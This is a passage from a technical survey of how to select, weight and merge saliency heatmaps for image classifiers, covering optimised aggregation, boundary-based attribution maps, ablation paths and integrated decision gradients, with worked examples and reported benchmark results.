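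Bhatt and colleagues concluded that, to minimise sensitivity, a weighted sum of two attribution methods should put all the weight on one of them. This weighting minimises the upper bound they prove, which is the weighted mean of the two sensitivities. But the merged map's sensitivity can be lower than the bound, because the two maps can change in different directions. Suppose a small change to the image moves one map by $(0.3, 0)$ and the other by $(0, 0.4)$. With weights of 0.64 and 0.36, the merged map moves by $(0.192, 0.144)$, a distance of 0.24, which is less than either map moves alone.

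We can work out when selecting one method really is best. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the root-mean-square changes in the two maps, with $s_1\le s_2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the changes. The steadier method should get all the weight only if

$$r\ge\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0 and the ratio is 0.75, so a mixture is better. Two equally sensitive methods are always worth mixing unless their maps change in exactly the same way.

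An average of several heatmaps can be more complex than any of them. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total absolute score. It is 0 if only one feature has a nonzero score. The maps $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a complexity of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has a complexity of 0.69, the highest possible value for two features.

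They therefore propose two schemes whose result is never more complex than the simplest starting map. The first moves each map towards the average, and the average towards each map, one feature at a time for as long as the complexity falls. The second, region shrinking, repeatedly takes pairs of maps and keeps the simplest mixture of each pair. On one image of a handwritten 4, the simplest original map had a complexity of 3.688. Moving one feature at a time reduced this to 3.575, and region shrinking reduced it to 3.208.

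Region shrinking can only achieve this by cancelling scores of opposite sign. For example, $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, -0.2)$ average to $(0.8, 0)$, which is simpler because it hides a disagreement about the second feature. That seems a poor reason to prefer it. Without such conflicts, the entropy of a mixture is never lower than that of its simplest member, so selecting that member is the best choice.

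Bhatt and colleagues also reduced sensitivity by explaining a case with the average Shapley values of its nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. On hospital records, this lowered the average sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.31. But the average leaves out the patient's own Shapley values, so the explanation is about similar patients.

### Optimising the weights for each prediction

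Four years later, Thomas Decker and colleagues found a way to optimise for faithfulness as well. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, they compute new weights for every prediction. Their method works for quality measures of the form

$$Q(E)=\mathbb E\big[\lVert RE-t\rVert^2\big]$$

$R$ is a random query applied to the map, and $t$ is the result a good map would produce. Lower values are better. One such measure is *infidelity*, for which Decker and colleagues blur a random fifth of the image. $R$ adds up the map's scores in that area, and $t$ is the drop in the model's output. They also use average sensitivity, for which $R$ returns the map unchanged and $t$ is the map of a slightly noisier image.

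The procedure starts by taking the absolute values of each method's scores and dividing them by the largest one. For infidelity, it then draws 50 random areas and records each map's error, $e_j=RE_j-t$, on each of them. Because the weights add to one, the error of the merged map is the weighted sum of these errors, so

$$Q(E^w)=\mathbb E\Big[\big\lVert\textstyle\sum_j w_je_j\big\rVert^2\Big]=\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jG_{ij},\qquad G_{ij}=\mathbb E[e_i\cdot e_j]$$

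The diagonal of $G$ contains each map's infidelity, and the off-diagonal entries show whether two maps' errors tend to have the same direction. For sensitivity, $e_j$ is the change in map $j$ when noise is added to the image.

The problem is convex. $Q$ is an average of squared lengths, so it can't be negative for any choice of weights, which makes it a bowl-shaped function of them. Any mixture of two permitted weightings is also permitted, so the permitted weights form a convex set. A standard solver can therefore find the global minimum without getting stuck in a worse local one. To optimise several measures together, we can add their matrices.

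For example, suppose covering region 1 lowers the output by 0.6 and covering region 2 lowers it by 0.4. The maps $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ have errors of $(0.2, -0.2)$ and $(-0.3, 0.3)$. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 cancel these errors and give exactly $(0.6, 0.4)$. If the second map were $(0.9, 0.1)$ instead, both maps would overrate region 1, and selecting the first map would be best.

Some popular tests don't fit this framework. Deletion tests and the pointing game depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so their results jump as the maps' weights change. Decker and colleagues also list a check that rewards a map for changing when the network's weights are randomised. A minus sign in its formula makes the function concave, so its minimum is always at a corner of the permitted set, where one map has all the weight.

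On the samples used for tuning, the optimised map can't score worse than the best single map or the plain average, since both are among the permitted weightings. For new samples, Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen weights are within

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16J/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best possible score, where $n$ is the number of tuning samples. Quadrupling the samples halves this bound, and adding methods barely raises it. But the bound has no force at the sample size they used. The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest possible squared error. With seven methods, 50 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the formula therefore allows a gap almost four times as large as any that could occur.

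Decker and colleagues scored the merged maps on 200 fresh samples for each of 500 ImageNet images. Across five networks, weights tuned for sensitivity reduced sensitivity by 14% to 29% compared with the plain average, and weights tuned for infidelity reduced infidelity by 7% to 25%. In every case, the tuned map beat all the individual methods on the measure it was tuned for. On VGG16, for instance, the map tuned for sensitivity scored 0.424, against 0.515 for the least sensitive single method, so combining maps can be better than selecting one.

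The best weights varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and different networks favoured different methods, so one fixed set of weights could not replace the optimisation. Decker and colleagues also merged six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how few regions they were pushed to highlight. The versions that highlighted few regions received more weight when the object was small.

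Tuning for infidelity took about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image. Tuning for sensitivity took 8 to 37 seconds, because every attribution method has to process every noisy copy. A few methods may be enough. On ResNet18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, and using seven lowered it only slightly further, to 2.43.

### Simpler and learned alternatives

Other researchers tried to merge maps without optimising weights for each prediction. Borisov, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used a small network that learns which patterns are common in its inputs. It has one input per attribution method and a single hidden unit, which represents whether a pixel truly matters. For pixel $i$, it outputs

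$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j v_jE_{j,i})}}$$

If all pixels share the same $v_j$, this ranks the pixels exactly as a weighted sum would. The machine learns the weights from patterns of agreement between the maps, not from a quality score. The method assumes that the maps' errors are independent, as does the theory behind rank voting, but this is unlikely for closely related attribution methods.

The machine can also produce an inverted map, because swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" in the hidden unit fits the data equally well. To catch this, Borisov and colleagues either compare the result with the plain average or compute both versions and keep the one with the better quality score. On 10,000 small photographs, the merged map scored 0.18 to 0.19 on deletion (lower is better), against 0.25 for the plain average. It did slightly worse on insertion (higher is better), with 0.76 to 0.77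 against 0.79. Integrated Gradients alone also reached 0.19 on deletion.

In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) could not reproduce the improvement in deletion on their own data. They tested formulas from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by weighing a high expected value against uncertainty. Only one formula, the mean score at each pixel minus half the standard deviation between methods, did better than the plain average overall. It raised the insertion score on ImageNet from 0.381 to 0.390 and left deletion almost unchanged.

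Mahlau and Nolde chose the settings of all their rules on ImageNet and then applied them to photographs of traffic signs, which is a useful test of overfitting. Subtracting half the standard deviation still helped slightly, with an insertion score of 0.680 against 0.674 for the average. The Boltzmann machine scored only 0.631, although it had beaten the average on ImageNet.

They also found that including the weakest maps lowered the scores a little, so selecting a few good methods could have done better than merging all seven. They still recommend using all seven because testing every method for each new application would be tedious, which is reasonable when the loss is small.

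In 2024, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compared the plain average with two more elaborate rules. One weights each method by how little its maps change when someone adds noise to the image or replaces the network. The other trains a regression model to predict the outline of the labelled object from the twelve methods' maps.

| Rule | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Time per image |
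|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single method | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.720 | – |
| Plain average | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.790 | 0.1 s |
| Weighted by quality | 0.024 | 0.344 | 0.760 | 49 s |
| Trained on outlines | 0.102 | 0.735 | 0.810 | 42 s |

The weighted map was steadier under noise than the plain average, as expected from a method that gives more weight to steadier heatmaps. But it was no better on pixel flipping and distinguished classes less well. The differences between the merged maps in the pointing game were not statistically significant.

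Normalisation made a larger difference than weighting. When Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues standardised the maps by median and interquartile range instead of mean and standard deviation, the plain average's pixel-flipping score worsened from 0.023 to 0.061. Mahlau and Nolde found that rescaling each map to between 0 and 1 gave the best insertion score, while dividing each map by its total or its length gave the best deletion score. Standardising by mean and standard deviation came close to the best on both.

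### Separate weights for each class

*Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (Kumar, Dhamale and Sundaresan, 2026) describes a system that learns weights for each class and pixel, whereas all the rules above give a map the same weight everywhere or treat every class alike. The system locates several types of brain lesion, but its training labels cover only which types are present in each image. Its classifier produces a map for each lesion type at four depths. Maps from early layers have fine detail, which suits compact lesions, while those from deep layers are coarser and suit diffuse lesions.

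A small additional network chooses the weights. For class $c$ and layer $l$, it produces a weight $w^{l,c}_i$ at every pixel $i$, and the merged map is

$$E^c_i=\sum_{l=1}^{4}w^{l,c}_i\,E^{l,c}_i,\qquad w^{l,c}_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_{l=1}^{4}w^{l,c}_i=1$$

Training rewards maps that separate each lesion type from the background, overlap little with the maps for other types, and together cover the area that a separate network identifies as abnormal.

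Kumar and colleagues tested the learned weights by replacing them with a uniform average. They measured overlap with expert outlines using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. For the core of brain tumours, the learned weights made little difference (0.766, against 0.760 with the uniform average). For epidural haemorrhage, the rarest type of bleeding in their data, the learned weights raised the score from 0.540 to 0.623.

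These scores come from a final segmentation network trained on the maps, and they measure whether the system finds the lesions, not whether the maps are faithful to the classifier. If the classifier used the same pixels as evidence for two lesion types, faithful maps would overlap, but training penalises overlap. The learned weights are therefore better suited to outlining lesions than to auditing the classifier.

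### Does a tuned map do better on other measures?

A map tuned to a quality measure will score well on that measure but may be no more faithful in any other respect. For example, the regression model trained on outlines had the highest score in the pointing game, but its pixel-flipping score was twice as bad as that of a typical single method. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues noticed that its maps tended to highlight the centre of the picture and ignore the edges.

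Decker and colleagues' results are more favourable. The table shows how their maps for ResNet18 scored on several measures. Tuning for infidelity used blurring, so infidelity and faithfulness correlation with zeros as the filler are new but closely related tests. The removal test, which is less closely related, deletes the highest-scoring pixels, fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings, and measures the change in the network's confidence, averaged over removals of 10% to 90% of the image.

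| Weights | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Infidelity, zeros (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation, zeros (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method on each measure | 0.483 | 3.14 | 0.44 | −9.84 |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 3.16 | 0.43 | −9.57 |
| Tuned for infidelity | 0.471 | 2.82 | 0.47 | −9.50 |
| Tuned for sensitivity | 0.410 | 2.97 | 0.46 | −10.37 |
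| Tuned for both | 0.427 | 2.83 | 0.49 | −10.25 |

The weights tuned for infidelity still helped with a different filler, so they had not merely adapted to blurring. On the removal test, however, they did slightly worse than the plain average overall, doing better when up to 40% of the pixels were removed and worse from 50% onwards. The paper's main results include only removals of 10%, 20% and 30%, where tuning looks like a clear success.

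Surprisingly, the weights tuned for sensitivity did best on the removal test, possibly because of which methods were available. Guided Backpropagation and VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had the lowest sensitivity on this network and were also the two best single methods on the removal test. Weights that favour low sensitivity would then also favour maps that do well on that test. Low sensitivity alone does not show that a map is faithful, since a map that looked the same for every image would have a sensitivity of zero.

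With a different set of methods, which included Grad-CAM, tuning for sensitivity lowered the faithfulness correlation below that of the plain average on three of five networks. On DenseNet121, the correlation was 0.339, compared with 0.370 for the plain average. Tuning for infidelity also had a drawback, as it made the maps more sensitive than the plain average on four of five networks. Tuning for both measures, which Decker and colleagues recommend as the default, avoids the worst of these trade-offs.

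There is also a theoretical reason not to treat infidelity as faithfulness in general, which is that the map with the lowest infidelity depends on which perturbations we choose. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for this map, the least-squares fit of the output changes to the perturbations. For a network that needs either one of two regions, but not both, covering one region at a time gives the regions scores of $(0, 0)$, as in an occlusion map. If we always cover both, the output drops by 1 and the two scores must add up to 1.

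Merging existing maps requires far fewer estimates than using the same formula to compute the best map directly. Fifty random areas are far too few to estimate the 50,176 scores of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, but they are a much more reasonable basis for choosing seven weights. Using only mixtures of existing maps also limits how far the result can adapt to the quirks of one measure.

Recent work has strengthened the case for testing with several measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) examines cases in which accepted measures rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These measures include *sufficiency*, the drop in output when only the marked regions remain, and *comprehensiveness*, the drop when those regions are removed. A good explanation should score low on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness.

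Such a reversal can occur in the earlier example of a network that needs either both regions 1 and 2 or both regions 3 and 4. A heatmap marking regions 1 and 2 has perfect sufficiency because they are enough to keep the class, but removing them changes nothing, since regions 3 and 4 remain. If a heatmap marks regions 1 and 3 instead, they are not enough to keep the class, but removing them breaks both pairs. Weighting or selecting by sufficiency would therefore favour the first heatmap, while using comprehensiveness would favour the second.

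*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) goes further in optimising a single definition of faithfulness. It trains a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion and deletion curves, instead of merging existing maps. It replaces the abrupt choice of the top-ranked pixels with a version that works with gradient-based training. On average, its maps were more faithful by these curves than those of leading attribution methods, faster to compute and more robust. The paper explicitly assumes that the curves define a desirable kind of faithfulness. Anyone who doubts that would need to check the maps with a test not used in training.

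## Selecting a heatmap by the nearest decision boundary

We can select a heatmap by its score on a quality test or by the geometry of the classifier. The direction of a decision boundary near an image shows which pixel changes would change the model's answer. If a display explains only one boundary, the primary boundary, a natural choice is the one nearest to the input.

### One boundary in a linear classifier

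A linear classifier with two classes computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and picks the first class if the result is positive. Its boundary, where $f(x)=0$, is a straight line for two features and a flat surface for more. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and is called its *normal vector*.

For example, let $f(x)=3x_1-4x_2-5$, so that $w=(3,-4)$. The input $(8,1)$ has a score of 15. The shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to $w$, which has length 5, so the nearest boundary point is $(6.2, 3.4)$, and the input must move at least $15/5=3$ units to change the predicted class.

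*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2022) argues that the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier is the normal vector $w$ of its decision boundary. Other directions, such as $(1,0)$, also raise the score, but they do not describe the boundary. The input gradient equals $w$ at every input, so SmoothGrad's average also equals $w$, as does the average gradient in Integrated Gradients before the method multiplies it by the difference from the baseline. All three recover the normal vector of the only boundary, so there is no choice to make between them.

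### Many boundary segments in a neural network

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units. For a given image, some of these units are on and the rest are off, outputting zero. Images with the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, inside which the network is a linear function. At the edge of the region a unit switches and this function changes, so the decision boundary consists of many flat segments joined at angles. Each segment has its own normal vector and gives its own candidate map.

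A small example is $f(x)=\min(5x_1,x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $5x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1-x_2)$. Suppose the network recognises an object when $f(x)>0$, so both features must be positive. The boundary has two segments, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$. The input $(0.3, 1)$ is 0.3 units from the first and 1 unit from the second. At this input, $5x_1=1.5$ is larger than $x_2=1$, so the output equals $x_2$ and the gradient is $(0,1)$, which is normal to the farther segment, $x_2=0$.

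A gradient can also be normal to no real segment at all. Wang and colleagues explain that this happens when the linear function around the input would reach the boundary only outside its own region, where the network follows a different function. They also prove a bound on the mismatch. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point and the gradient $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance from $x$, then

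$$\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert\le\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The plain gradient is therefore a good substitute for the gradient at the boundary if the boundary is close or the gradient changes slowly.

For other cases, Wang and colleagues propose two maps. The *Boundary-based Saliency Map* (BSM) is the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead of at the input:

$$\mathrm{BSM}(x)=\nabla f_c(x')$$

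The *Boundary-based Integrated Gradient* (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with the nearest boundary point as its baseline. Because the gradient is constant within each linear region, we can write the integral as a sum over the regions $P$ on the line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\sum_P \ell_P\,w_{P,i}$$

Here $w_P$ is the gradient in region $P$, and $\ell_P$ is the share of the line inside it. BIG uses the nearest boundary only to decide where to start. It then adds up the directions of the segments around the input (or of their extensions) and gives more weight to regions that cover more of the line.

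In the example, the nearest boundary point is $(0,1)$. Along the line from there to $(0.3,1)$, the gradient is $(5,0)$ for the first two-thirds and $(0,1)$ for the last third. The weighted average is $(3.33, 0.33)$. Multiplying this by the distance moved in each feature, $(0.3, 0)$, gives $(1,0)$.

| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
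| BSM | 5 | 0 |
| BIG | 1 | 0 |

The maps point to different features, and each is correct about what it measures. A slight change to feature 2, but not to feature 1, would change the score. However, the smallest change that would reverse the decision is to feature 1. Readers need to know that a boundary map is about reversing the decision.

With more than two classes, BSM is not exactly a normal vector. The boundary between class $c$ and a rival $j$ is where $f_c=f_j$, so its normal is $\nabla f_c-\nabla f_j$. If $f_c=3x_1+x_2$ and $f_j=3x_1-x_2$, the normal is $(0,2)$, because feature 1 changes both logits equally and cannot affect the choice between the classes. BSM uses only $\nabla f_c$, which is $(3,1)$, so it attributes most of the importance to feature 1.

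### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested both maps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs that the network ResNet50 classified correctly. Each photograph had a hand-drawn box around the object, covering less than 80% of the picture. The table shows three of their measures. *Localisation* is the area where the box and the positively scored pixels overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. *Energy* is the share of the map's total positive score that lies inside the box. The *positive share* is the sum of the positive scores inside the box, divided by the sum of all scores there, ignoring signs. The last column shows the energy for a second ResNet50, trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

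| Method | Localisation | Energy | Positive share | Energy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

BSM matched the plain gradient on every measure in the table. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary segment may not be enough to capture the relevant features, so they developed BIG. BIG also outperformed Adversarial Gradient Integration, an earlier method that starts from adversarial examples but follows the winding path of the search instead of a straight line.

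BIG's largest lead is in the positive share, 0.87 against about 0.50, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In the linear example, BIG gives $(1.8\times3,\ -2.4\times-4)=(5.4, 9.6)$. Both scores are positive even though feature 2 has a negative weight. The same happens with every linear classifier, because the move from the nearest boundary point to the input is proportional to $w$, and multiplying it by $w$ squares each weight. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(24,-4)$ for the same input.

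Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, derive the same property and present it as an advantage. It makes the map easier to read, since each score shows how much the input's value favours the class compared with the value at the boundary. But if all the scores are positive, the map has a perfect positive share regardless of where the object is.

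The localisation score has a similar weakness. If the box covers half of the picture, a map with positive scores on a random half of the pixels would score $0.25/0.75\approx0.33$, the same as BSM and the plain gradient. A map with positive scores on every pixel would score 0.5. Some of BIG's improvement to 0.38 may therefore come from having more positive pixels rather than from finding the object.

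Energy is a better test because spreading positive scores evenly over the picture does not raise the energy above the box's share of the area. On the standard network, BIG's energy was 0.54, higher than Integrated Gradients' 0.50 but about the same as SmoothGrad's 0.55. On the robust network, BIG scored 0.74, clearly ahead of the next-best method in the table at 0.65. Like the pointing game, these measures all test agreement with people rather than fidelity. In the 2021 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues add that many boxes miss a relevant object or are too large.

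Robust training also brought the ordinary maps closer to the boundary maps. The mean distance between the plain gradient and BSM fell from 8.48 on the standard ImageNet network to 0.41 on the robust one. The 2021 version concludes that Integrated Gradients gives "effectively identical explanations" with much less computation if developers train a robust network. That claim is too strong, given the difference in energy on the robust network. But for the plain gradient, moving to the nearest boundary seems to add little once a network is robust.

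### Finding the nearest boundary

Finding the exact nearest boundary of a ReLU network is equivalent to proving how far someone can alter an image without changing its class, which is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues instead ran three algorithms that search for adversarial examples, and kept the closest example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the image slightly in a direction that makes an error more likely, while staying within a distance limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack also tries to keep the change small. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

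The choice of algorithm can greatly affect the distance to the boundary found. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, PGD alone found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.412. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this to 0.120. A map based on PGD alone could therefore have started from a boundary more than three times as far away as one that another algorithm could find. The 0.120 figure is itself an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest boundary.

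On ImageNet, the search succeeded for 72.1% of images with the standard network. For the others, the software used the last point PGD had tried, which was still on the same side of the boundary. More than a quarter of the "boundary" maps for this network were therefore computed without a boundary point. The average scores in the table include both groups, so we cannot tell whether BIG does better when the search succeeds.

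The adversarial examples for the standard network were also very close to the originals, at an average distance of 0.548. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, the distance corresponds to a typical change of $0.548/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.0014$ per value, which is about a third of one brightness level out of 256 and too small to see.

A boundary map for "Labrador" compares the photograph with an almost identical one that the network misclassifies. A reader may mistake this for what distinguishes a Labrador from another breed. The map is more useful for finding out how someone could fool the network than for finding out what the network has learned about Labradors.

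Using the nearest boundary avoids the arbitrary choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients, which scores black pixels zero with a black baseline and white pixels zero with a white one. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network classified as a Labrador. BIG gave more credit to the black dog, and a further experiment in which they altered the image supported this. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) also uses adversarial examples as baselines, on the grounds that they make attribution a search for the features that change the model's decision.

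But the nearest point depends on how we measure distance. In the linear example, straight-line distance gives BIG scores of $(5.4, 9.6)$. If we instead minimise the sum of the changes to the two features, only feature 2 changes, by 3.75, and the scores become $(0, 15)$. If we minimise the larger of the two changes, both features change by about 2.14 and the scores are about $(6.4, 8.6)$. The classifier has only one boundary, so these differences come entirely from the distance measure.

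Morasso and colleagues also want the boundary point to lie among realistic inputs, since a network's boundary is unreliable where it had no training data. Their algorithm starts from a real example and moves towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class is currently less likely. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 50%, where the search stops. After many searches, the user picks the boundary point closest to the input.

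They tested this only on synthetic data with two classes, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. The boundary points the algorithm found agreed with those found by other methods. But they judged the resulting maps mainly by whether the scores were positive, which does not show that the maps are more accurate.

### Reducing a sequence of masks to one map

Hiding parts of the image leads to a different kind of boundary. An *ablation path* is a sequence of masks that starts with the whole image hidden, for example behind a blur, and gradually reveals it. At step $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, the network receives

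$$x_t=m_t\odot x+(1-m_t)\odot x'$$

where $m_t$ is the mask, $x'$ is the blurred image and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask reveals a share $t$ of the image, and each mask contains all the earlier ones. A search can look for the order that keeps the class score as high as possible along the way. We then need to reduce the sequence to one map.

We could average all the masks, take the mask at which the predicted class changes, or compare two paths that stay on opposite sides of the boundary for as long as possible and average the difference between them. These results differ for the earlier network, which predicts the class only when regions 1 and 2, or regions 3 and 4, are both visible. If the main path reveals the regions in numerical order, the class first appears when regions 1 and 2 are visible. The second path reveals region 3 before region 2, so the class appears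 one step later.

| Reduction | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four masks | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mask where the class changes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average difference between the two paths | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The average preserves the order in which the regions appeared, but the differences between its scores don't match how the network uses the regions. Region 1 scores higher than region 2 although the network needs both to predict the class, and region 3 scores 0.5 although the network already predicted the class without it.

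The class-change mask shows a region that is enough for the network to predict the class, which one can check by showing the network only that region. But the mask shows only one such region, and a path that started with regions 3 and 4 would have led to the mask $(0,0,1,1)$ instead.

The difference between the two paths shows that, once region 1 is visible, revealing region 2 instead of region 3 changes the decision. Region 1 scores zero because both paths reveal it at the same step, even though the network needs it as much as region 2. A reader could easily mistake this zero for a sign that region 1 is irrelevant.

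Averaging loses less information here than it did for the unrelated maps in earlier sections. If every mask either fully shows or fully hides each pixel, and pixels stay visible once shown, a pixel's average is the share of the path on which it is visible. We can then recover every mask by thresholding the average. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 gives the class-change mask. A display could show the average as a heatmap and outline the class-change mask on top. If masks are partly transparent, different sequences can have the same average, so we may not be able to recover the masks from it.

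The pointing game is a poor way to compare these reductions. For a sequence of all-or-nothing masks, the highest point of the average is the part of the image that the path revealed first. The class-change mask is itself all-or-nothing, so it has no single highest point. A fairer comparison would apply all the reductions to the same paths and test whether the model still predicts the same class when only the highlighted area is visible.

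In *Saliency as a Schedule*, Singh and Namboodiri optimise a single map and derive all the masks from it, so they don't need to reduce several maps to one. Applying 20 thresholds to the map produces masks that cover 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the image. The optimiser then adjusts the map to raise the class logit when only the highlighted areas are visible and lower it when those areas are hidden. The final heatmap is the optimised map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

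They compared it with four common attribution methods by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. With the network VGG16, their map reached 0.615 on CIFAR-10 and 0.526 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The best of the other methods, Guided Backpropagation, reached 0.469 and 0.391. The improvement is clear, but the optimiser optimised nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The method also does not use the point where the class changes, so its map does not show how much of the image the network needs.

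### Several boundaries or several crossings

Selecting only the nearest boundary makes a map unstable when two boundaries are almost equally close. Suppose a network computes $\min(x_1,x_2)$ and detects an object if the result is positive. At $(0.50, 0.51)$ the nearest boundary is $x_1=0$, and BSM gives $(1,0)$. Increasing $x_1$ to 0.52 makes $x_2=0$ the nearest boundary, and BSM gives $(0,1)$. All the attribution moves to the other feature, although the class stays the same.

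Attackers can exploit such abrupt changes. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* describes how imperceptible noise can drastically alter the map of an input near a transition without changing the predicted class. Averaging the two maps in the example would give a steadier result, $(0.5, 0.5)$, but would hide the fact that changing either feature is enough to change the predicted class. When the distances are as similar as 0.50 and 0.51, showing both maps with their distances is more informative.

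A path through the inputs can also cross boundaries several times. BIG avoids this when it starts from the true nearest boundary point, because any other crossing on the line to the input would be nearer. Repeated crossings are still possible from an approximate boundary point or a black baseline. Morasso and colleagues consider maps from such paths corrupted because they mix the directions of several boundary segments. Integrated Gradients still splits the change in output correctly, but the resulting map no longer describes a single boundary.

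Repeated crossings are a particular problem for a class-change mask. Suppose the class appears when 20% of the image is visible, disappears at 40%, and returns at 70% and stays. The mask at 20% shows a small region that is enough for the class, while the mask at 70% shows how much of the image must be visible before adding more stops changing the answer. A binary search would start at 50%, find the class absent, and then find the crossing at 70% without testing the smaller mask. Checking the class at every step avoids this problem and takes little extra work when there are only 20 masks.

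### Gradual transitions

The predicted class changes at a precise point, even if the network's confidence barely changes there. With many classes, one class might take the lead at a probability of 21%, against 20% for the next. If its probability then climbs slowly to 95%, the class-change mask leaves out most of the evidence behind the final confidence. Chockler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's confidence required far more pixels than its choice of class, which suggests that this can happen often.

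Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, avoid choosing a single crossing point. They observe that the output often changes rapidly on one part of the path from the baseline and hardly at all on the rest, where the gradients are noisy. Their method (IDG) multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output $F$ is changing:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

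Here $\alpha$ is the position on the path from a black image to the input. Walker and colleagues also concentrate their samples where the output changes most. In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the path.

On 5,000 ImageNet images with ResNet101, IDG had an insertion score of 0.592, compared with 0.498 for Integrated Gradients (higher is better), and a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.181 (lower is better). The weighting accounts for only part of this improvement. In a separate test with evenly spaced samples, weighting raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and concentrating the samples raised it further to 0.586. Walker and colleagues did not compare IDG with BIG, so these results do not show whether it is better to weight the whole path or to start from the nearest boundary.

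IDG's scores are also harder to interpret than those of Integrated Gradients. Walker and colleagues say that the scores still sum to the change in output, but under the formula they sum to $\int_0^1(dF/d\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as $\alpha^2$, the total is 4/3 instead of 1.

A larger problem arises if the output falls along part of the path. Suppose that over three equal stretches, feature 1 raises the output by 1, feature 2 lowers it by 1, and feature 1 raises it by 1 again. Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 2 and −1, while IDG gives them 6 and 3. Feature 2's IDG score is positive because IDG multiplies a negative gradient by a negative rate of change on the falling stretch, so the feature appears to support the class although it counted against it. Walker and colleagues' theory assumes that the output never falls, but it does fall when a path enters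 a class, leaves it and enters it again.

### When there is no crossing

Some searches find no boundary. For the standard ImageNet network, Wang and colleagues' PGD search went no farther than a distance of 1.1, so a failure means only that it found no adversarial example within that limit. A wider search might find one. Proving that none exists within a given distance requires the same heavy computation as finding the exact nearest boundary. A sequence of masks crosses no boundary if the network still recognises the object in the fully blurred image. A stronger blur or a different filler may produce a crossing, but the map then depends on that choice.

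An average of the masks or an ordinary Integrated Gradients map is still available in these cases, but it should not be labelled a boundary map because it does not show what would change the predicted class. The display could instead state how far the search went and that the class did not change.

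## Selecting or combining heatmaps for competing classes

Searching for the nearest boundary determines which competing class a heatmap is about, but we can also choose the class ourselves. A network with 1,000 classes has 999 competing classes for every prediction, and each can have its own map. We can show one of these maps, usually the one for the runner-up, or combine them all.

### Maps for one pair of classes

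A pairwise map shows what favours the predicted class $c$ over one named competitor $j$. For gradient maps, it is the gradient of the difference between the two logits:

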